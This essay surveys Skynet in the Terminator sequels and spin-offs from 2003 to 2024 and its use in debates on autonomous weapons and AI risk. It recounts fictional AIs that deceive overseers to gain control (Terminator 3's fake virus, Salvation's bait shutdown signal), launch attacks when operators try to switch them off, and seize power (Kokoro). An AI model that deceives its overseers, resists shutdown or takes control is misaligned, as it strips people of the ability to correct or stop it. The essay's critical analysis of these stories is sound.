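# Skynet in the Terminator sequels and spin-offs, 2003 to 2024, and its part in the debate on AI risk

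## Skynet becomes software: the works of 2003 to 2009

Skynet is a fictional artificial intelligence (AI), built to defend the United States, that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films and their spin-offs. It first appeared in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), in which a soldier from the future explains that Cyberdyne Systems, a private company, built it for the US nuclear command, which trusted it to run everything. It came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war. After the survivors defeated it, Skynet sent a Terminator, a killing machine made to look human, back in time to murder Sarah Connor, the mother of their leader, John.

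*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how Skynet came to attack humanity. Congress funds the system, which takes over all strategic defence decisions from humans in August 1997. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russian retaliation will kill its enemies at home. The series calls this attack Judgment Day.

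Cyberdyne owes its breakthrough to the remains of the first Terminator. At the end of the 1991 film the Connors destroy those remains and the company's research, so Skynet should never exist. Every later sequel therefore has to explain why there is still an AI, and the makers have chosen which earlier works to keep. *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) follows both Cameron films. The television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009) also follows them, but leaves out *Terminator 3*. *Terminator Salvation* (2009) leaves out the series and keeps most of *Terminator 3*. *Genisys* (2015) rewrites the events of 1984 and drops the other sequels, *Dark Fate* (2019) follows only Cameron's two films, and the anime *Terminator Zero* (2024) tells a separate story set in Japan.

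### *Terminator 3* (2003)

In Jonathan Mostow's film, 1997 has passed without a war, and John Connor, now a young man living rough, half hopes that the danger is over. The Terminator that arrives to protect him says that he and his mother only delayed the war. Cyber Research Systems (CRS), a US military developer run by an Air Force general, Robert Brewster, has taken over Cyberdyne's patents and the work on Skynet.

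In Cameron's films, Skynet is the product of a contractor, Cyberdyne. The company is most prominent in the 1991 film, where much of the plot concerns its offices and its chief engineer, Miles Dyson. In the 2003 film, the armed forces build Skynet themselves. Viewers could easily miss the change because, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes, Mostow cut the scene in which Brewster speaks plainly about the patents.

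CRS wants Skynet to make strategic decisions in real time and to protect military networks from cyberattack. The second job leads to disaster when a virus that nobody can trace spreads through servers around the world and begins to reach defence systems. Skynet could remove it, but only if Brewster connects Skynet to those systems. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, presses him to connect it, and he does. The virus turns out to have been Skynet. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3* entry describes it as a trick by the newly self-aware system to make the military grant it autonomy.

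CRS's own robots then kill the staff. Before he dies, General Brewster sends John and his daughter Kate to a mountain bunker called Crystal Peak, where John expects to find Skynet's core and blow it up. They find an old fallout shelter, cut off from modern networks. Brewster sent them there only so that they would survive. Skynet has no core because it now runs on ordinary computers all over the planet. The missiles launch while John and Kate listen to the radio. "It was software, in cyberspace," John says in the closing narration. The blog post *On the Terminator* (2013) later used this line to end some thoughts on how far digital devices had already spread through daily life.

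This changes more than Skynet's address. In the 1991 film the attempt to switch it off comes first and the attack is the response, so a viewer can at least imagine calmer operators and no war. In 2003 nobody tries to switch Skynet off. It has spread beyond CRS before anyone there knows that it is awake, and it gets the weapons by creating an emergency that it alone seems able to end. The officers keep their authority until the last moment and use it to give control away. Blowing up a laboratory, which seemed to work in 1991, would no longer help. (The film passes over one awkward consequence: a nuclear war would wreck many of the computers and power stations on which such a program depends.)

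In their own accounts, the filmmakers discuss influences other than the internet's enormous growth since 1991. John Brancato (2009), who wrote the script with Michael Ferris, recalled on his blog that the producers had set conditions, including a friendly Schwarzenegger and a female enemy. The script that Mostow first sent the pair ended with nuclear warheads that land but fail to explode. Their own first draft, in which a microscopic robot in John Connor's brain made him a secret agent of Skynet, nearly got them fired. (*Genisys* would later turn John against humanity by similar means.) Brancato and Ferris then wrote the safe script that the producers wanted, but decided that they could justify it only by ending the world in the last scenes and so recovering the fatalism of the 1984 film.

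Mostow's memory is vaguer but compatible with this. Twenty years after the release, he told the magazine Starburst that he could no longer say how the ending came about. He said that everyone in the story talks about an event they are trying to prevent, and that letting it happen was the best ending available. He also said that when he heard about a third film, he first suspected that somebody wanted to make money. In Paul Fischer's interview *Jonathan Mostow for “Terminator 3”*, given at the time of the release, he said he took the job because of John Connor's state of mind. Connor does not know whether he is the future leader of the world or a drifter with delusions.

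None of these accounts explains why Skynet became software. The most likely reason is the plot, because if the heroes are to reach their target and still lose, the target has to be missing. An abandoned ending supports this. Brancato says that Mostow shot background footage for a version in which another Schwarzenegger arrives in the shelter and averts Judgment Day, in case test audiences demanded it. According to TV Tropes, this Terminator would have destroyed Skynet's core, so the happy ending required Skynet to have one. Mostow told Starburst in 2023 that he finds the film "completely relevant" to present-day AI, but this is poor evidence of what he had in mind in 2003. The film took $150 million in the United States and $283 million abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *McG* (2009), a profile of the next film's director.

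### *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009)

Josh Friedman, who created the television series for Fox, told Houldsworth (2007), in *The Other Terminator 3*, that he considered it the third *Terminator*. James Middleton, one of his producers, spoke of an entirely new timeline. The makers were also open about their commercial motives. Warner Bros. had approached Friedman, who thought it looked like a good job, and Middleton told MovieWeb that he expected the series and the coming film to advertise each other.

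Sarah and John jump from 1999 to 2007, with Judgment Day now due in 2011, and look for the origins of Skynet. Their best lead is the Turk, a chess computer built privately by Andy Goode, a former Cyberdyne intern and assistant to Dyson. Goode named it after an eighteenth-century chess automaton that was a hoax. Derek Reese, a fighter from the future who has information that Goode helped to create Skynet, kills him. The killing achieves nothing because somebody else already has the machine.

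The buyer is ZeiraCorp, a technology company. Its chief executive, Catherine Weaver, is a shape-shifting Terminator who has taken the place of a dead woman and is struggling to raise the woman's young daughter, Savannah. Weaver makes the Turk the basis of a larger AI, which acquires the name John Henry. She brings in Savannah's child psychologist, Boyd Sherman, who treats the program much as he would a gifted child. When the power fails at ZeiraCorp, John Henry keeps itself running while Sherman dies. It bears him no malice, but nobody has taught it that his death matters.

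Weaver responds by giving the AI, John Henry, more schooling. She connects it to the body of a captured Terminator, which gives it a face and hands but keeps it tethered in the basement, and she has James Ellison, a religious former FBI agent, teach it ethics. Christianity Today's *Terminator odds and ends* (2009) singled out the lesson in which Ellison tries to explain that it is wrong to let someone die, and noted that he bases the rule on his own beliefs. This makes the rule hard to teach, because John Henry does not share those beliefs. Savannah gets on better with John Henry than with Weaver.

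When Weaver connects John Henry to the internet, its knowledge grows fast, and a second AI breaks into it. The attacker descends from Dyson's old work at Cyberdyne, and evidence links it to a company called the Kaliba Group. By now the Connors believe John Henry is Skynet. In the last episode, Weaver tells them that Skynet is their common enemy and that she has been raising John Henry to fight it.

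The series has two AIs, with different builders. It adds to the Skynet story the idea that an AI's conduct may depend on how people teach it. In the 1984 film, Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond and seems to become hostile as soon as it becomes self-aware. John Henry starts out ignorant and does harm, but can be corrected. The plot is a poor test of the idea, however, because John Henry and its rival differ in origin as well as upbringing, the viewer learns almost nothing about how Kaliba trained its machine, and the story ends before John Henry has to sacrifice anything to take a side. In addition, the character in charge of John Henry's moral education is a Terminator that is trying to win a war.

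Friedman came to the theme through the family drama. He told Gizmodo, in *Josh Friedman Talks The Philosophy Of Sarah Connor*, that he had built the ZeiraCorp household to mirror the Connors, with a mother, a boy called John, an uncle figure and a sister. The machine is in the position of the son, so it needs bringing up. When the interviewer suggested that the show's machines, including John Henry with its ethics lessons, were trying to become human, Friedman disagreed. He said that most of them imitated people to do their jobs better, while John Henry did not yet know its purpose and would have to be "more than human" to achieve it. He thought its willingness to ask silly questions was a sign of high intelligence, one usually found only in children.

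He was blunter than his characters about whether anyone can stop Skynet, telling the science-fiction site io9 in 2008 that "Skynet is probably inevitable." The Connors try to prevent it because they must, and he was interested in how people live when they know they are going to die, and in what sort of leader John becomes with a machine at his side. The series never reaches its own Judgment Day, so it gives no new account of what sets off the attack.

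The pilot of *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* aired after a football game, and half of its audience had gone by the second episode, according to Strange Horizons. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Sarah Connor Chronicles’: Josh Friedman bares all* (2009) reported that Fox cancelled the series after 31 episodes and blamed the ratings. /Film's *Fox Canceling The Sarah Connor Chronicles Killed An Intriguing Terminator Plot* reports that Friedman said in 2018 that a third season would have given much of its time to Weaver and her possible alliances with humans.

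### *Terminator Salvation* (2009)

*Terminator Salvation*, directed by McG (Joseph McGinty Nichol), came out a few weeks after the television series ended. It was the first Terminator film to take place almost wholly after Judgment Day. There was some confusion about how it fits with *Terminator 3*. Martin (2008), in *Comic-Con*, reported that *Terminator 3* "doesn't exist" for the new film. McG later said in CBR's *McG Talks Terminator Salvation* that he was keeping to the first two films and "to a large degree" to *Terminator 3*, and leaving out the television series. John Connor's marriage in the film to Kate, a character introduced in *Terminator 3*, supports McG's account.

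By 2018 Skynet has won the nuclear exchange and is trying to kill or capture the survivors. Who built it and why hardly matters any more. It runs a worldwide network of machines from fortified factories. For the first time it has a face and a voice. On a monitor in its San Francisco base, it appears to the prisoner Marcus Wright as people he has known, chiefly Serena Kogan, a dying scientist played by Helena Bonham Carter, and explains its plans to him at some length. Brancato, who had written the early drafts with Ferris, called this version of Skynet an embarrassment.

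Two deceptions drive the plot. In one, Skynet deliberately leaks a radio signal that appears to shut its machines down. The Resistance's commanders test the signal, trust it, and transmit it from their submarine to open an attack on the San Francisco base. The transmission lets a Skynet aircraft find the submarine and destroy it with the whole high command aboard. Most of the Resistance survives because Connor, who distrusts the plan, has persuaded the other units to stand down. Skynet here offers a means of shutdown as bait, whereas in the 1991 film an attempt at shutdown provokes it.

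Skynet's other deception is Marcus, who does not know he is part of it. He was a murderer on death row who in 2003 signed his body over to a project of Kogan's at Cyberdyne. This is hard to reconcile with *Terminator 3*, where Cyberdyne's work has already passed to the military. He wakes fifteen years later believing that he is an ordinary man. He has a human heart and brain in a metal skeleton, and a chip at the base of his skull steers him, without his knowledge, towards John Connor and the teenage Kyle Reese, who will one day travel back in time and become John's father. Because Marcus sincerely wants to help the people he meets, he is a far better infiltrator than a machine that only pretends to. But that sincerity also leads him to tear out the chip and help rescue the prisoners when Skynet tells him what he is. The plan is also flawed because Skynet keeps Reese alive to lure Connor,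 even though Reese is at the top of its list of people to kill. Connor's side destroys the base, but most of the global network keeps running.

McG was the only one of these makers to cite technology at the time as a reason for his film's approach. In Rotten Tomatoes' *McG Talks Terminator Salvation*, he compared the improving Terminators to successive Apple computers and argued that reality had caught up with Cameron's science fiction. His examples were replacement shoulders, late pregnancies, the human genome and mood-altering drugs. These all concern changes to the human body and mind, which suits a film about Marcus, but they have little to do with how a computer might come to control an arsenal. He described the film to Martin as showing "the becoming of Skynet", at a stage when its machines were still crude.

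The writers had more practical reasons for creating Marcus. Schwarzenegger was already governor of California when the producers first called about a fourth film, near the end of 2003. In Screenwriter's Utopia's *CATWOMAN co-writer John Brancato Talks TERMINATOR 4 and WESTWORLD* (2004), Brancato said that the star could no longer carry the series, so they had to invent a new leading character. The idea of a machine with a human brain came out of meetings on machine consciousness and the electronic enhancement of soldiers, to which the producers had invited futurists and officials from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real research therefore had some part in Marcus's origin.

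The question of what Skynet wants kept coming up in the same meetings. The producers and Mostow, who was still attached, insisted on an answer. Brancato thought the question slightly foolish, because a truly alien mind would be beyond human understanding. He and Ferris still tried a version in which Skynet has predicted human extinction and destroys the world to save the species, which survives as nearly immortal human-machine hybrids living contentedly in a clean suburb. They found this close to silly and never solved the last act. The finished film drops the suburb and gives Skynet a plan but hardly any motive beyond survival. It earned about $371 million worldwide, less than *Terminator 3*, and critics panned it. Two weeks after the release, Brancato's agents told him that the producers wanted to discuss a fifth film.

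## An operating system, a cyberwar program and a rival AI: the works of 2015 to 2024

The company behind *Salvation* filed for bankruptcy in August 2009 and never made a fifth *Terminator* film. The rights changed hands before the producer Megan Ellison bought them at auction in 2011. Her brother David's company, Skydance, joined her and then took over the project with Paramount. Skydance has co-produced every *Terminator* film and series since.

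### *Terminator Genisys* (2015)

Alan Taylor's film opens in 2029 with the Resistance about to win. Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984, John Connor sends Kyle Reese after it, and Kyle finds that the past differs from what he was told. An unknown party sent another Terminator back to 1973, and it has raised Sarah, who calls it Pops, since she was nine. She plans to travel to 1997 and stop Skynet there, but Kyle has begun to remember a second childhood in which he hears a warning about something called Genisys. He persuades her to go to 2017 instead.

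Genisys is an operating system that will link all of its users' devices, and Cyberdyne is about to release it worldwide. Danny Dyson designed it with funding from his father Miles, who is alive in this timeline and runs the company. The public is eager to have it, but Cyberdyne is also building it into the country's defences, and some people are uneasy about relying so heavily on one system. A clock counts down to the launch in October 2017, which is now the date of Judgment Day because Skynet will come online everywhere.

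David Ellison said that the film drew on the idea of the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control. He thought people were so addicted to their devices that it was easy to imagine Skynet getting into every part of their lives because "you invited it in." The crew used the headquarters of Oracle, the software company that the Ellisons' father founded, as the exterior of Cyberdyne's offices.

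Customers install Genisys willingly, which changes the mood of the story because Skynet no longer needs a fake virus to get itself connected. But their willingness changes the mechanics less than Ellison's remark suggests. They are putting an operating system on their phones without knowing what it is, and they have not agreed to give it control of missiles. Cyberdyne and the armed forces have arranged that, as they did in 1991. Without that control, Skynet could spy on the whole world and wreck its communications but could hardly start a nuclear war.

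People also have help building this Skynet. A Skynet from another timeline, in the body of a Terminator called Alex, joins the Resistance as a recruit, attacks John Connor and turns him into a machine made of microscopic particles. John then travels to 2014 and helps Danny Dyson finish Genisys. In *Terminator 2* Cyberdyne learned from the wreck of a Terminator, but here a working one helps the company directly. The story of a public welcoming the system that will destroy it would be more troubling if a machine from the future had not helped to build that system.

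Inside Cyberdyne, Skynet appears as a hologram that grows up as the heroes lay their bombs. Three young actors play it at about ten, in its early teens and at eighteen, and then Matt Smith, who also plays Alex, takes over. It is developing so fast that John can cut the countdown from thirteen hours to fifteen minutes. John Henry, in the television series, was also a kind of child, but he had a tutor and could be wrong, while the hologram grows only in power. It tells the heroes that primates took millions of years to evolve while it takes seconds, that human talk of peace is a lie, and that "my existence is inevitable."

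The scriptwriters, Laeta Kalogridis and Patrick Lussier, did not share that view. They reportedly liked *Terminator 3* but wanted to escape its suggestion that Judgment Day must come. They therefore treated all the timelines as coexisting, and filled five whiteboards working out how they connect. In their scheme, the Skynet that sends Alex takes John because he is the best weapon humans have. It has already lost in several timelines, which undermines the hologram's claim of inevitability.

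At the end of *Terminator Genisys*, the heroes destroy the Cyberdyne complex before Genisys launches, and no war breaks out in 2017. A scene during the credits shows Genisys's core undamaged in a chamber below the ruins. Skynet had no core in *Terminator 3*, and giving it one here provides the heroes with a target and leaves room for a sequel.

Casting and story probably shaped the film more than any view of computing. The writers began with the need to keep Schwarzenegger, by then 67, at the centre, and Cameron suggested that a Terminator's living skin could age. Taylor said he was combining the love story of the first film with the father-and-son story of the second. The film earned $440.6 million worldwide, but only $89.7 million in the United States and Canada. Skydance cancelled the two planned sequels, and nobody explained who had sent Pops.

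### *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019)

Cameron returned to produce the next film, directed by Tim Miller, and said they were treating the other sequels as "a bad dream." In its story, the raid on Cyberdyne in the 1991 film therefore succeeded, and Skynet will never exist. But the Terminators it had already sent back are still at large, and in 1998 one of them, following Skynet's orders, kills John Connor in Guatemala.

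In 2020 a newer machine arrives in Mexico City to kill Dani Ramos, a car factory worker. Grace, a mechanically enhanced soldier, has come from 2042 to protect her. Grace's enemy is Legion, an AI developed for cyberwarfare, and her history has no Skynet or John Connor. Legion set off a nuclear catastrophe after people came to see it as a threat, then built an army of machines to kill the survivors, whom Dani will lead.

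Sarah removed the company, the chief engineer and the salvaged parts, but much the same war is coming anyway. This implies that the danger lies in the pursuit of such systems, which somebody will continue after any one project fails. Josh Friedman, who shares the story credit, had told io9 a decade earlier that Skynet was probably inevitable. Miller made the more modest claim that destroying Cyberdyne was bound to change the future "but no one knew how," and said that Sarah, who made the choice, was the right person to face the results.

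The film does little to support the larger claim. Viewers learn about Legion's origin only from Grace's short account, which leaves out who ordered it, who built it and whether anyone objected. Legion also resembles Skynet too closely. A second group of engineers might well lose control of a second military AI, but that AI is much less likely to also disguise metal skeletons as people, invent time travel and send an assassin after one future leader. Those features are there because this is a *Terminator* film, and they make it hard to tell which parts of the repetition are meant as a comment on technology.

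The story also contains evidence against the claim. The date of the original Judgment Day, 29 August 1997, passed without incident, and the cities are still standing in 2020. Stopping one company took one night and delayed the catastrophe by more than twenty years. It did not prevent the catastrophe, but the long delay suggests that particular projects do matter. The characters never ask whether they could stop Legion too, although Grace can name it and say what it was for, and there is apparently still time. Nobody looks for its builders, and in the last scene Sarah and Dani drive off to prepare for the war.

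Miller's reason for the search was that he wanted the humans of 2042 to be losing to Legion, which was so strong that their only hope was to go back and "strangle it in the crib." Cameron disagreed and asked what was dramatic about humans losing. They had planned a trilogy, and a second film might have taken up the search. But *Dark Fate* lost heavily, grossing $261 million on a budget of at least $185 million, and no second film was made.

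After killing John, the Terminator has no Skynet to give it another order. It settles in Texas, calls itself Carl, sells curtains and helps a woman raise her son. It develops a conscience and begins sending Sarah anonymous messages that tell her where other Terminators will arrive. Cameron pointed out that audiences had seen a Terminator programmed to be bad and one programmed to be good, and that neither had free will. He wanted one that was weighing the morality of what it had done under orders. Carl's self-awareness leads to remorse over twenty years, whereas Skynet's leads to nuclear war within moments in *Terminator 2*. The film offers no explanation for this beyond their different circumstances, since Skynet's operators were trying to switch it off and Carl had a family and no enemies nearby.

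### *Terminator Zero* (2024)

Mattson Tomlin wrote this eight-part anime for Netflix, and Masashi Kudō directed it at the studio Production I.G. The studio asked for a Japanese element, and the makers set the story in Tokyo. Tomlin has said he treats all the earlier films as having happened, which the plot allows because each journey into the past creates a new timeline.

The story begins in August 1997, on the eve of Judgment Day. Malcolm Lee, a scientist at the company Cortex, has built Kokoro, an AI whose name means "heart" or "mind", to compete with Skynet. He knows what Skynet will do because he comes from the future, though he admits this only in the seventh episode. He grew up among survivors who shunned him for suggesting that people could change the nature of machines. He built an android, Misaki, and travelled with her to 1983, but she lost her memories on the journey. She now keeps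 house for his three children, who think she is human.

Malcolm plans to launch Kokoro because he believes only another AI can hold off Skynet. A Terminator has come to kill him and the children, and Eiko, a Resistance soldier from 2022, has orders to prevent the launch because the Resistance blames Kokoro for its own ruined world. Malcolm's more immediate problem is that Kokoro may not want to fight Skynet. It has studied human history and concluded, much as Skynet did, that people are not worth protecting.

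Malcolm spends several episodes trying to change Kokoro's mind. When asked for a time when humanity lived at peace, he cannot name one and falls back on the human will to survive. This is a weak reply, because Skynet also has a will to survive, and wanting to live does not show that humanity deserves protection. Then Skynet launches its missiles, hitting much of Asia as well as the Americas, and Malcolm activates Kokoro before they have settled the argument. Unlike General Brewster in *Terminator 3*, he faces a real attack and has a fair idea of the risk.

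Kokoro promptly takes control of Japan's robots, overpowers the armed forces and offers to protect the population if it submits. It justifies the violence by citing science fiction in which people enslave robots. Malcolm keeps talking to it, now more about himself than about history, and shares his memory of his wife's death. In the last episode the Terminator stabs Malcolm, who tells Eiko as he dies that she was his mother in his own timeline. Kokoro finally decides to defend humanity against Skynet.

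His elder son, Kenta, who resents him and has a gift for reprogramming robots, must finally decide whether to destroy Kokoro. The Terminator drags the boy to a device that would do so with an electromagnetic pulse. It tells him that one day he will make peace with Skynet and send this Terminator back to remove Kokoro. Kokoro's robots destroy the Terminator, leaving Kenta in control of the device. Warned that Skynet will attack again, he spares Kokoro and goes into hiding with his brother and sister, Eiko and Misaki.

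Malcolm's evidence from history fails to persuade Kokoro, who gives the answer he wanted only at his death. Kenta decides only whether Japan can do without Kokoro while Skynet is still firing. He never has to decide whether a country should live under a protector that seized power by force, and the season ends before showing how Kokoro will use that power. The Terminator's offer of peace also goes untested. Tomlin hoped for five seasons, in which the children would grow up during the war and develop radically different views of people and machines.

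In February 2026 Tomlin confirmed that the series had ended after one season because too few people had watched it. Cameron has been trying to write another film. In 2025 he told CNN's Christiane Amanpour, in an interview quoted by Popverse, that he had been unable to get far because "I don't know what to say that won't be overtaken by real events." He later said the film would have new characters and no Schwarzenegger, according to Star 101.9. Linda Hamilton, who played Sarah Connor, answered "I'm out" when an interviewer asked about returning (Jackson, 2026, *Linda Hamilton On 'Terminator 7'*).

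### The six works compared

| Work | Builder | Stated purpose | Where the AI runs | What sets off the attack | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Cyber Research Systems, for the US military | Strategic decisions; protecting military networks | Ordinary computers worldwide | Brewster connects Skynet to defence systems to remove a virus, which is Skynet | No |
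| *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009) | John Henry: ZeiraCorp. Its rival: apparently the Kaliba Group | John Henry: to fight Skynet. Its rival: unclear | John Henry: ZeiraCorp's basement. Its rival: unclear | The series ends before Judgment Day | Open |
| *Terminator Salvation* (2009) | Of little importance to the plot | Defence, before the war | A worldwide network with fortified factories | The attack is already in the past | The heroes destroy one base; most of the network survives |
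| *Terminator Genisys* (2015) | Cyberdyne, with help from a converted John Connor | Linking people's devices; also part of national defence | Cyberdyne's complex until launch, then everywhere | The launch itself | The heroes prevent the launch, but the core survives |
| *Dark Fate* (2019) | Legion: unknown | Cyberwarfare | Unclear | People come to see Legion as a threat | Skynet: yes. Legion: nobody tries to prevent it |
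| *Terminator Zero* (2024) | Skynet: as in Cameron's films. Kokoro: Malcolm Lee at Cortex | Skynet: US defence. Kokoro: to counter Skynet | Kokoro: Cortex, acting through Japan's robots | Skynet attacks soon after activation; Malcolm then launches Kokoro | The war begins; Kokoro defends humanity |

The AI's builder and hardware vary most, and the hardware usually suits the plot. Nuclear war features in every work, as something the characters remember, live through or expect. The threat also survives every victory, probably because most of the makers hoped for another instalment.

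In all the large disasters, Skynet or Legion deliberately turns on people as enemies. Neither ever causes a catastrophe by carrying out an instruction in a way that the people who gave it failed to foresee. The closest the six works come to such an accident is a single death, that of Boyd Sherman in the television series.

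## How officials, researchers and journalists have used Skynet

The sequels gave Skynet new builders and new hardware, but officials, researchers and journalists who mention it in arguments about real AI mostly mean the military computer of Cameron's 1984 and 1991 films. They also tend to conflate it with the Terminators it sends out. A robot that picks its own targets and a computer that takes over an arsenal are different dangers, and a precaution against one may not protect against the other.

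### Weapons policy

In January 2016 an interviewer at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about driverless convoys and unmanned undersea craft. Selva answered that building such vehicles was the relatively simple part, according to the Brookings transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). The hard part, which he called the "terminator conundrum", would be knowing what a vehicle was going to do once it could kill and had an intelligence of its own.

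The interviewer pointed out that a smart sea mine already detonates when it hears a certain signal. Selva replied that engineers write and test the code for such a weapon, so they know precisely how it will behave. He was willing to let an AI learn a target's signature and find the target, but a human had to decide whether to attack. His conundrum is about whether commanders can predict what a single weapon will do, and it does not involve Skynet.

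Skynet entered the discussion through the press. In August, at another think tank, Selva said that until the United States knew what limits it wanted, it could not tell whether somebody was on the way to building "something like a Terminator", with no conscience. Garamone (2016), reporting the talk for the Defense Department's own news service, opened with a worldwide defence network that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity, and suggested that the idea might not be so far-fetched. About a week later, Mulrine Grobe (2016), in *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously*, attributed that thought to Selva and called the network "Skynet-style". In Garamone's report the comparison is the reporter's own, though Selva may have said more on stage than Garamone quoted. *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016), Breaking Defense's coverage of the January speech, carried a still from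 *Terminator 3*. Skynet becomes software in that film, but the still shows an army of robots.

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, tried to distance the Pentagon's plans from Skynet that autumn. In The New York Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), he regretted "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet" and said the plans were closer to Iron Man, a superhero who gets his powers from the suit of armour he wears. He said there would "always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, doubted the value of such promises. According to the security news site OODA Loop, he argued that by the time a decision reaches the human operator it is probably too late, and that simple error by people, machines or both is far more likely than an AI turning hostile.

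Keeping a man in the loop is a better safeguard against Cameron's Skynet, which takes strategic decisions away from people, than against the Skynet of *Terminator 3*, which deceives the man in the loop, General Brewster. Danzig worried more about honest mistakes than about deception, but the weakness is much the same, because the person in the loop can judge only by the information the machines provide.

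Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, met the same kind of reassurance while campaigning for a treaty against autonomous weapons. He told Crowder (2017) that a very senior Defense Department official, who had consulted experts, had assured him with a straight face that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet. In a later essay, Russell (2022) compared the weapons' autonomy to that of a chess program, which chooses its own moves without evil intent or self-awareness. The official may well have been right about Skynet, but Russell was worried about scale. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none would need a human supervisor, one command could release them all.

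Russell wanted an image to replace Skynet, and helped to make *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which tiny drones recognise and kill selected people. Opponents called that science fiction too. The Russian ambassador to the UN talks told him angrily that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2017) that the film was "very much science fiction." Russell and colleagues replied to Scharre in 2018, complaining again that defence officials dismissed autonomous weapons by calling the "Skynet thing" unlikely. The ambassador's forecast now looks wrong, since Turkish-made drones autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, according to a UN report that Russell cites. The Libyan case does not settle Scharre's objection, which was to the film's leap from military drones to mass killings by terrorists all over the world.

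At the UN talks, the people who brought up the films were mostly defending autonomous weapons, and the films' fame made it easy to present their opponents as hysterical. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, wrote that no campaigner mentioned *Terminator* in the debate at an early meeting of experts in Geneva. However, one of the invited experts opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the campaigners of "hype".

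Carpenter reports that when worried scientists first approached humanitarian organisations about autonomous weapons, the organisations declined to take up the issue because it sounded like science fiction. When they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, they chose the lurid name on purpose. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if they never mentioned it, so it was better to address it first and then discuss the real world. Carpenter later interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

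Carpenter writes in the campaign's defence, but it kept less distance from Hollywood than she suggests. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, told her that its first press release had said it was not talking about the Terminator. But in February 2014 the campaign's own website published Wareham's piece "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", which is in the reference list of Carpenter's 2016 article. Other opponents of the weapons have both rejected and used the comparison with film robots. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* says that the weapons are not self-aware humanoids plotting to take over, while Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* likens a killer robot to Schwarzenegger's assassin.

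Researchers compared Cameron's two films with the US government's written submissions to the talks from 2014 to 2022 and found similar "machine guardians" in both, such as the Terminator that guards and obeys a boy in the 1991 film. The submissions present autonomous weapons as a way to protect people from harm, carry out human commands and use force with superhuman accuracy. Russell heard American and British delegates make this case in Geneva. He replied that it assumes armies will use the new weapons much as they use drones, and that far more civilians could die if more parties use them more often and against different targets. The likeness to the film is real, but it is weak evidence that the film influenced the submissions, because a government that wanted such weapons would probably make these arguments anyway.

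### The dispute over AI risk

People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have often found the films embarrassing. In the week that *Terminator Genisys* opened in 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from new technology, announced 37 research grants worth about $7 million. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that the danger of the "Terminator scenario" was not that it would happen but that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). His statement did not mention the new film's Skynet, an operating system called Genisys. This was a missed opportunity, because one of the grants was for making AI systems explain their decisions to people, and the film's customers would presumably have avoided Genisys if they had understood it.

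The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea that AI could threaten human existence, has admitted that his wife "teases me about the Terminator and the robot army." The remark appears in the BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the existential risk from AI to an "optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives." Such a system pursues the goal that people gave it. If they described the goal badly, it may do enormous damage without hating anyone or being conscious, and they may be unable to undo the result. The BBC compared this to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which causes havoc by following its instructions too far. People who have learned from the Terminator films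 to watch for hatred will relax when they find none, and may never check whether the instructions were good.

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, made the same distinction between indifference and malevolence. Its example of malevolence is Skynet sending robots to gun down crowds, and a footnote cites *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* as well as the film. The series is an odd choice because its AI John Henry, who lets Boyd Sherman die without malice, is a fair example of indifference.

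A pseudonymous writer, skluug, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, that the risk from AI does resemble the Terminator story. People may one day build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. In Cameron's films of 1984 and 1991, Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, not because it hates them. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it survives and nobody interferes, so very different goals can lead to the same hostile acts. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The journalist Kelsey Piper had mocked stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity", and the podcaster Sam Harris had warned against imagining AIs that turn "spontaneously malicious". On skluug's reading, neither description fits those films.

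Skluug is right about the dialogue but combines two motives that the BBC article separates. In 1984 Skynet, built to deal with an enemy, overinterprets its programming and decides that everyone is the enemy, while in 1991 it acts to save itself. The 1984 version is therefore closer to the careless programming that worries Bostrom, though that reading rests on a few lines of dialogue. Later versions are harder to defend in this way. The hologram in *Genisys*, which lectures on human dishonesty, sounds much more like the villain that Piper and Harris had in mind.

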